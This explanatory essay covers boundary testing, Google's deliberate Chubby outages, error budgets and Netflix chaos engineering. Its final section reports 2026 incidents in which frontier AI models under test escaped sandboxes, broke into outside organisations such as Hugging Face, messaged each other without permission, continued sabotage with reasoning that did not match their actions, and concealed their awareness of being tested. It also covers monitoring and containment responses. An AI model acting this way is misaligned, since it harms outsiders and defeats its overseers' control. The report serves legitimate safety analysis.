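The highest value shows that the faulty program changes its label between 100 and 101 kilograms. To tell that this border is in the wrong place, the tester must also know that a BMI of exactly 25 counts as overweight.

The choice of distance also determines which boundaries the search can find. A distance based only on length cannot distinguish two labels with the same number of letters, and it makes the change from 9 to 10 look important only because 10 has an extra digit.

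### What the automated search found

Dobslaw and colleagues combined the derivative with two search methods in a tool called AutoBVA. Both methods start from random inputs. *Neighbour sampling* compares the starting input with adjacent inputs and keeps any pair whose outputs differ. *Boundary crossing* changes one input in larger and larger steps until the output changes, then narrows the gap to the two neighbouring inputs on either side of the boundary.

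They tested the tool on four Julia functions. One turns a number of bytes into text such as "2.1 kB", two calculate a BMI, one as a number and the other as a label, and the fourth creates a date. The tool grouped similar pairs so a tester would not have to read thousands of near-duplicates. The table gives averages over ten runs of ten minutes each. "Kinds" are the groups of similar pairs, and the total for each function combines all runs.

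| Function | Pairs, neighbour sampling | Pairs, boundary crossing | Kinds, neighbour sampling | Kinds, boundary crossing | Total kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte count | 12 | 57 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| BMI label | 8,233 | 1,399 | 15 | 14.2 | 15 |
| BMI number | 27,581 | 2,959 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Date | 4,352 | 897 | 5 | 7.5 | 11 |

For dates, neighbour sampling found almost five times as many pairs as boundary crossing but fewer kinds of border, because most of its pairs showed the same few changes, such as the step from day 0 to day 1.

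Some of the borders were expected, such as the change from "999.9 kB" to "1.0 MB". Others would have been hard to guess. The byte counter accepted the value "true" and printed "trueB". The BMI function classified a person one centimetre tall as underweight at 0 kilograms and severely obese at 1 kilogram, which suggests it should reject such heights. Given two consecutive, very large years, the date function returned years with opposite signs, neither of which matched the input.

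Dobslaw and colleagues had no formal specifications for these functions, so they could not say how many of the surprises were faults. They also did not compare the tool with human testers. The functions were small and took only whole numbers, for which distance is much easier to define than it is for web pages or medical records.

A search that only maximizes the derivative tends to return many versions of the same border, so Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues (2026) made variety an explicit goal in *SETBVE*. Their tool sorts pairs of inputs into a grid by features such as the length of the inputs and how many of the two cause an error. It keeps the pair with the highest derivative in each cell and alters the stored pairs to fill empty cells.

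Akbarova and colleagues compared the new tool with AutoBVA on ten programs. For dates, different versions of the new tool filled between 52 and 80 percent of the cells that any run had reached, while AutoBVA filled about 5 percent. The new tool's average derivative was slightly lower. Its simplest version, which only sampled at random and stored results in the grid, did about as well as the more elaborate ones, so the gain came mainly from keeping varied pairs. They measured variety but did not test whether it helps people find more faults.

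### Why there is little reason to stay inside

A failed test on an isolated copy of a program is a violation, but it causes no harm. The tester can restart the program and try again, so they don't need a risk tolerance to limit the number of failures.

Letting several tests land on the far side of an unknown border makes it much faster to find, as in the egg-drop problem. Repeatedly halving the range of weights from 20 to 200 kilograms takes at most eight tests, compared with up to 181 if only one test may land on the far side. Boundary crossing uses the same kind of halving, which was too risky for SafeOpt to use with a quadrotor.

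Testers who avoid inputs beyond a boundary can also leave a fault there for somebody else to find. Dobslaw and colleagues (2020) point out that an attacker could deliberately enter a date beyond Julia's limit to cause errors in software that relies on it.

### When a simulator puts the border in the wrong place

Many machines are too dangerous to test freely, so engineers search for their limits in a simulator. *An industrial experience report on applying search based boundary input generation* (2026) applies boundary search to systems in which software controls physical equipment, a category that includes self-driving cars and robots. In these systems, a small change in operating conditions can cause a large drop in performance or a safety violation. Software that learns from examples adds another difficulty, because nobody specified its boundaries. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025),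 in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, search for these boundaries with a tool called Mimicry, which uses the probabilities in the system's output.

A simulated crash costs almost nothing, but the limit it reveals may differ from the limit on a real road. Suppose a simulated car travels at 50 kilometres per hour, takes half a second to react to a pedestrian and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 19 metres to stop. If a real car on a damp road slows by only 6 metres per second every second, it needs 23 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the simulated car stops in time, but the real car would hit them at about 22 kilometres per hour.

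At 10 metres both cars hit the pedestrian, and at 40 metres both stop in time. The simulator's error changes the outcome only near the border, where a boundary search concentrates its tests. Engineers can still use the simulator to identify the critical situations, but they then need to check the border on a test track with a dummy pedestrian and leave a margin on the road at least as large as the simulator's likely error.

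### Tests that reach the outside world

A test can also do harm if the program is connected to something outside the test environment. Suppose a tester of a hotel booking program enters a departure date that is earlier than the arrival date. An isolated copy will at worst show an error message, but a copy connected to a real payment service may charge a customer for an impossible stay.

Testers often replace the outside service with a dummy that only records requests. This removes the harm but has the same problem as a simulator, because the dummy may accept a request that the real service would reject. Cutting off every connection is harder when the program under test chooses its own actions. In 2026, tests of AI models affected systems outside the test environment.

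Some limits don't exist in a copy of the system, because they depend on how real users and other services behave. Google planned outages of its live internal service Chubby to learn how much other services relied on it. Such a test can harm real users, so the number and length of the failures matter again.

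## Google's planned outages of its Chubby service

Chubby is an internal Google service that helps other programs coordinate their work. It failed so rarely that teams across the company wrote software that could not run without it, and their services failed when it did. Google's engineers responded by shutting Chubby down in any quarter when it had exceeded its reliability target. They used the remaining allowed downtime to reveal which services had come to depend on it.

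### Error budgets

A *service level objective* is a target for a measure such as availability, the share of time a service works or the share of requests it answers successfully. The *error budget* is 100 percent minus the target. Over 30 days, a target of 99.9 percent permits about 43 minutes of downtime.

| Target | Permitted downtime in 30 days | Permitted failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
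| 99% | 7.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 10 |

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, explains why the company does not aim for 100 percent reliability. Each improvement in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and users seldom notice it because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. If a service earns $1 million, raising its availability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth only about $900. Google therefore treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, and wants its services to exceed it only slightly.

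Product managers set the target and a monitoring system measures the result. Developers may release new versions as long as some of the error budget remains. Thurgood (2018) estimates in *Example Error Budget Policy* that changes cause roughly 70 percent of Google's outages, so a team with plenty of budget left can release more often.

Thurgood's policy covers an imaginary online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks and has a target of 99.9 percent, its error budget is 1,000 failed requests. If it exceeds that budget, the team stops all releases except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs until the game is back within its target. The four weeks are a moving window, so one bad day with 1,200 errors would stop releases for almost a month. If a single incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget (200 errors), the team must hold a review and commit to at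 least one top-priority fix for the underlying cause. The team can keep working on new features if the cause was a company-wide network failure.

### A service that almost never failed

Chubby is a lock service that several copies of a database can use to agree on which copy is in charge, so that two of them never accept conflicting changes. Programs also use it to store small configuration files and to find one another. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reports 61 outages in a sample equivalent to running one installation for 700 days. Fifty-two of them lasted less than 30 seconds and hardly affected most applications. The nine longer outages amount to about one every 78 days.

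Chubby's global installation has copies in five widely separated places and is almost always running. Burrows found that developers rarely thought about failure and tended to treat Chubby as always available. In one team's system, hundreds of machines began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby merely switched from one main server to another. At that time Google reviewed teams' plans for using Chubby, gave them software that shielded their programs from its outages, and checked after each outage for applications that had reacted badly.

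Despite those measures, failures of the global installation kept causing outages in other services, many of them visible to the public, as the engineer Marc Alvidrez recalls in Google's *Service Level Objectives*. Real failures were so rare that teams went on adding software that relied on Chubby never failing. Google then began to keep Chubby's availability close to its target. If real failures have not pushed availability below the target in a quarter, engineers take the service down deliberately.

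Suppose the availability target is 99.99 percent, which permits 13 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. If real failures have already caused 3 minutes of downtime, a planned outage can last up to 10. Scheduling it late in the quarter leaves less time afterward for a real failure to push the total over the limit.

Planned outages can help even if they don't reduce the number of services that fail. If teams add ten services every quarter that can't cope without Chubby, and Chubby has its first unplanned outage after three years, 120 services fail at once. With a planned outage each quarter, the same 120 services each fail once, but ten at a time. Engineers are ready for each planned outage and can end it when they choose, and each team learns of its mistake within months of making it.

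Testing a copy of Chubby on a separate network would not have revealed these mistakes, because they were in other teams' programs, which would not have been using the copy. To find them this way, engineers would have had to copy most of the company's software and reproduce realistic traffic. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a complete copy would differ from the live system, for example because simulated users behave differently from real ones. Searching Google's code would show which programs call Chubby, but not which of them can keep working without it. A program may also depend on Chubby indirectly, through another service.

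Alvidrez reports that the outages expose unreasonable dependencies soon after teams add them, but he gives no figures. Google's account does not include the length of the outages, the number of services that failed, or the effect on the public, and it does not compare the number of user-visible failures before and after the practice began. The account explains well why Google started the planned outages, but it is weak evidence of how much good or harm they did.

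### Two other planned failures at Google

*SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a similar exercise in more detail. Google had a set of servers, meant only for testing, that let teams try out internal services from outside the company. The servers could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to consider repairing them. Some experimental services that used them gradually became important, and a server failure lasting a few hours caused widespread alarm.

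The owners now block the servers once a quarter, after sending a warning and exempting a few services. The block lasts several hours, but they can lift it quickly if it causes a major problem. Afterwards they receive a list of the services that were using the servers improperly, and help the teams responsible move elsewhere. The list identifies teams that depend on the servers even if the warning gave them time to prepare.

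Google's *Emergency Response* describes a third test, in which engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred to find hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not reach important systems. The engineers stopped the test at once, but their method for restoring access failed because they had never tested it. Restoring access another way took up to an hour.

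For a service with a 99.9 percent target, an hour of complete failure exceeds the whole 30-day budget. Some of the affected systems failed only partly or intermittently, so it is unclear how much of their budgets the test used. The engineers had reviewed the test thoroughly and believed its effects would be limited. They found a serious flaw in a shared piece of database software and quickly repaired it. Google now requires teams to test how they would reverse an experiment of this size before they run it.

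### Live failures for a small share of viewers

Netflix also breaks parts of its live service on purpose, a practice it calls chaos engineering, but most of its experiments affect few people. The service is made up of hundreds of smaller ones, many of which are not essential. For example, if the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching fails, the film should start from the beginning.

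*A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an engineer diverts 0.3 percent of Netflix's traffic for 30 minutes. Half goes to servers where every call to a minor service fails, and half goes to normal servers for comparison. Even if everyone in the first half lost Netflix completely, the damage would equal a full outage of less than three seconds, about a thousandth of a 43-minute budget.

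*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version. In one example, each group contains 1 percent of users. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect at most 5 percent of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. They run only on weekdays from nine to five, when engineers are at work, and never while Netflix is moving traffic away from a region with problems. The system receives counts of successful and failed video starts every second, and stops an experiment if it harms viewers too much.

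The software that chooses the experiments excludes those it classifies as unsafe, such as disabling a service that has no backup or whose failure is known to keep people from watching. Some of the remaining experiments test the edge of this safe range directly by delaying a reply until just before or just after the waiting program would give up.

One such delay, of about 900 milliseconds, exposed a program that waited too long for replies. By default, these programs can handle ten calls at once. If each call takes at least 0.9 seconds, the program can handle only about 11 calls a second and rejects the rest. The engineers made the program stop waiting sooner. Basiri and colleagues also found services that were more important to the business than their owners had intended, much as Google had with Chubby.

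*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest figures. The tool it describes records which services contributed to a successful request, then disables one of them for a later request of the same kind. If that request also succeeds, the tool records what took over and looks for a combination of failures that would disable both routes. Starting the Netflix app involved about 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of failures. The tool covered them in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could have prevented people from watching.

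The tool found one serious flaw for every 18 experiments. The experiments used real viewers' requests, and the tool reported a flaw only if more than 75 percent of the requests in an experiment failed, so each discovery meant errors for at least a few viewers. Alvaro and colleagues do not report how many viewers were affected, but they disrupted only a small fraction of requests.

### What small experiments miss

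Exposing fewer people to failures also limits what engineers can learn. If a fault stops Netflix on a television model that one viewer in a thousand owns, total video starts in the affected group fall by 0.1 percent, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Basiri and colleagues could have included more owners of rare devices, but they were reluctant to expose a larger share of them to failures. If engineers count errors instead of successes, a single faulty device that keeps retrying can distort the result. The team had to substantially raise the error level that stops an experiment, which also allows more harm before it stops.

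A broader criticism, from Meiklejohn's (2024) doctoral thesis on testing such systems, is that experiments on live services can hurt customers and still miss faults that are rare or affect only some users. Finding more of these faults before release would avoid that harm, but it would not reveal how all of a company's services depend on one another.

A small experiment also puts little strain on the backups. If all of a service's users switch to a backup at once, they may overload it, but an experiment on 1 percent of them adds only about 1 percent of that load. A complete Chubby outage tests the full effect, but it puts every service that uses Chubby at risk. Netflix runs a similar test about once a month, when it redirects traffic as though an entire region had failed.

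Some outages happen without any part failing, so switching parts off may never reveal their causes. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces this problem by describing a day in 2019 when most Google Maps searches for places in Japan found nothing. Google is now adopting methods from safety engineering to anticipate such outages.

### Whether users have agreed

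Users have not consented to a planned outage. The usual reply is that the company published its target in advance, and that the harm is brief and reversible. This is a good answer for the teams that use Chubby directly, because they work for the same company, can look up the target, and are responsible for software that ignores it. It is less convincing for members of the public, who may lose access to a product because of a service they have never heard of.

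People who suffer a short outage often benefit in return, because they later use the more robust service. Participants in a phase I drug trial rarely benefit so directly. How brief and reversible the harm is depends on the service and on the engineers' preparations. After a two-minute outage, a viewer can restart a film, but a person who could not place an emergency call may suffer permanent harm. Google's failed database test shows that engineers can misjudge how quickly they can undo a change.

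A company can reduce these risks by keeping its internal target stricter than its promise to customers. Ross and Rensin give the example of a contract for 99.9 percent availability and an internal target of 99.95 percent. Over 30 days, a planned outage could use up the 22 minutes of downtime that the internal target permits and still leave another 22 before the company broke its promise.

### Drift in both directions

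Working close to a limit can change people's sense of what is normal. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) described how organisations move toward the boundary of safe operation as managers try to cut costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Each small saving seems harmless as long as nothing goes wrong. The simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced this drift, which shows that the explanation is coherent but doesn't show how often the drift happens.

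The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that a related process, which she called the normalization of deviance, had taken place at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to booster rocket seals after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept.

A software team that uses its whole error budget every quarter could similarly come to treat outages as routine and then ask for a looser target. Google's rules let a team loosen its target if it has trouble releasing new features. A fixed number, independent measurement and an automatic stop to releases make drift easier to notice, but only in what the budget covers. Google points out that a missing profile picture and a private contact list shown to a stranger are very different failures, although each might count as one error.

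Planned outages carry less of this danger than neglect does, because engineers who switch off a sound service can switch it back on, and can cancel the outage if a real failure has already used up the budget. A team that cuts back on maintenance makes its service more fragile and may need months to repair the damage.

Chubby also shows that leaving a tolerance unused can cause a different kind of drift. The people who relied on the service, rather than its operators, became careless because nothing they had experienced suggested that it could fail. Ross and Rensin describe the same pattern in a hypothetical service with a target of 99 percent that runs at 99.99 percent for six months. When it then fails for a few hours, customers are furious, even though the target permits about seven hours of downtime a month, because they have built their businesses around the reliability they actually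 received.

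## Tests of frontier AI models that affected outside systems

Frontier AI models are the most capable of their time. Before releasing one, its developer tests whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks, and whether it follows its instructions. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations outside the tests. Unlike the Chubby outages, which Google planned and could end at will, these events were unplanned, and the testers discovered some of them only months later.

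### Testing a model near its limits

Capture-the-flag exercises are a common test of hacking ability. Testers hide a piece of data in a simulated network and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. They usually switch off the safeguards that block such behaviour in released models, to measure what the model can do without them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluation organisation METR, lists not underestimating a model's abilities among the aims in company policies.

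Other tests give a model an opportunity to break a rule and record whether it does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for doing this in simulated high-stakes settings. In some tests, AISI gives the model a work history in which sabotage has already begun and checks whether the model continues the sabotage. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued it, the model's reasoning did not match its actions in 65 percent of those cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models.

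A test reveals most about a model's ability when the tasks are near the limit of what it can do, but very hard tasks can lead it to break rules. OpenAI's main hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) rarely gave up on such tasks, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked. When the agents began exchanging messages without permission, 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

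### What happened in 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during a test, its models had got past the controls separating them from the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. The models gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers and some private data, and used accounts on four other services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July.

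Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hack "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, drawing on news agency reports). OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, independently investigated the models' behaviour.

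The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The most serious case exposed login details and several hundred rows of a working database. In another, a model put harmful code online for about an hour, and the code ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and published its account a week later. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), noted that two of the organisations had not detected anything.

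The first search missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth break-in, from January, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, some on US government websites. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency.

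AISI also had an incident in July, while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software that someone else maintained. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

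| Tester | Internet access during the test | Runs that affected outsiders | When the testers found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | forbidden, but the models obtained it | – | ten days after the first break-in |
| Anthropic | forbidden, but open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 in the first search | up to seven months later |
| AISI | allowed | 9 of 43 | the same month |

### Accidents, not a tolerance used up

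Neither company's account of the break-ins mentions any amount of harm to outsiders that it had agreed beforehand to accept. OpenAI says the incident should never have occurred. Both companies had approved hacking tests because they mistakenly believed the models could not reach the internet. The break-ins were therefore accidents and can't count as examples of deliberately using up an allowed risk in order to learn.

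AISI's test came closer to using up an allowed risk in order to learn faster. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI accepted some additional risk to make the test more realistic, but it had not approved actions against outsiders. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

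The testers learned a good deal from the incidents, but they could have learned much of it at less risk. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections before the tests and watching the runs live would have helped it find its problem sooner. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. One OpenAI team had also seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious the May activity was.

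Other developers can learn from an accident only if they hear what went wrong. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, asked for more details "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a full technical report a month later.

### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

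In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. It also required monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools in training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity, much as a drug trial should stop after one serious reaction. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models.

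Despite these measures, a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI then used its strongest models to search for ways out of its new containment, and they found some, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. The search deliberately tested the containment rather than a permitted rate of harm. OpenAI can repair a weakness found this way before another model exploits it.

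OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets rules for research, staff use and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July, however, ten days passed between the first break-in and the alert that led to an investigation, so faster detection would have prevented more harm than a faster halt.

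OpenAI has also introduced written safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

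### What a deliberately weakened sandbox can show

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A strong sandbox may contain both a model that tries to get out and one that never tries, so the tester can't tell them apart. Anthropic therefore tests models in a deliberately weakened one. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, left such environments less often. Help Net Security reported in November that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

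This is good evidence that the newer model takes such opportunities less often under these test conditions. It does not give the chance of harm in the world, which also depends on the real barriers:

P(harm outside) = P(model tries) × P(barriers fail, if it tries).

If the barriers failed once in a thousand attempts, the chance of harm per scenario would be about 3 in 100,000 for Mythos 5.2 and 39 in 100,000 for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws in software. If its attempts succeeded 13 times as often as those of Mythos 5, the two models would have the same chance of causing harm.

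A low rate can still produce many violations when a model does a lot of work. If Mythos 5.2 had an independent 3.1 percent chance of a violation at each opportunity, it would have an even chance of at least one after 22 opportunities. Mythos 5, at its higher rate, would have a better than even chance after two.

Test conditions also affect the measured risk. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often its models compromised computer infrastructure while attempting the hacking tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. A test without those protections may therefore greatly overstate the danger to ordinary users, but more accurately reflect the danger during the developer's own tests.

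### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of scenarios and breaks the rules in 3.1 percent overall. If a is its violation rate when it suspects a test and b is its rate when it does not, then

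0.96 × a + 0.04 × b = 0.031.

If suspicion makes no difference, the model breaks the rules at a rate of 3.1 percent whether or not it suspects a test. If it never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, the rate when it doesn't suspect one is about 78 percent. The two figures come from different tests, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves this badly when unobserved, but the overall rate alone can't rule it out.

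Suspicion of being in a test can also make behaviour worse, because a model that wrongly takes the real world for a test may do more damage than one that knows it is real. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. At one point, Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack if the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that the internet was not real. In another incident, the research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

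Testers cannot solve the problem just by checking whether a model says it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72 percent) but disclosed its awareness more often (11 percent of interactions).

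### Whether safety frameworks state a usable tolerance

The published frameworks do not define risk tolerances precisely enough for anyone to use them up deliberately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not release a highly capable model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized", but it does not quantify that standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal use, but the model mainly responsible for the July incident was never meant for release.

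Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes risk in words, using terms such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". After the hacking incidents, the company's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". These terms are estimates of the risk, not limits on it. Nobody can use them to calculate how many more incidents would be allowed, as an engineer can calculate that a 99.9 percent uptime target allows 43 minutes of downtime a month.

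Describing these risks in words may be more honest than giving numbers, because small risks are hard to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in a million causes serious harm, a developer would need about three million runs without any such harm. Those runs would also have to resemble later use, and the developer might have to start the count again for a new model.

Even a precise violation rate would not distinguish minor violations from serious ones, and a developer can enforce it only by noticing every violation. Anthropic took seven months to discover the January violation.

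OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards work before exceeding each one. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not set the threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that developers should release increasingly capable models step by step and learn from how people use them. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that society adapts better to gradual change than to a sudden jump, and that developers need to learn and correct mistakes quickly because they can't predict every problem in the laboratory. OpenAI (2025) lists this "iterative deployment" among the foundations of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly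 proposes setting regulations now and strengthening them with experience.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first. Anthropic gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, while the public version, Fable 5.1, had stricter safeguards. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 while it improved its filters, even though this blocked some harmless requests. A developer can learn from a release without aiming for the highest risk it would accept, by starting well below that limit and relaxing restrictions as evidence accumulates.

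Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI, reject this reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers normally learn from failures because they survive them and can try again, but that they would get no second attempt with an AI capable of overpowering humanity. Tests on weaker models can't fully rehearse for such an AI, because it would have options that those models lacked. On this view, a long record of successful releases is weak evidence that releasing such an AI would be safe.

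Which side is right depends on how closely the failures of today's models resemble those of much stronger ones. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation of its analysis that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. The July break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", led to stronger safeguards while the damage was still limited. But a model got out again two months later, and gradual release could not have prevented either event because both happened before release.
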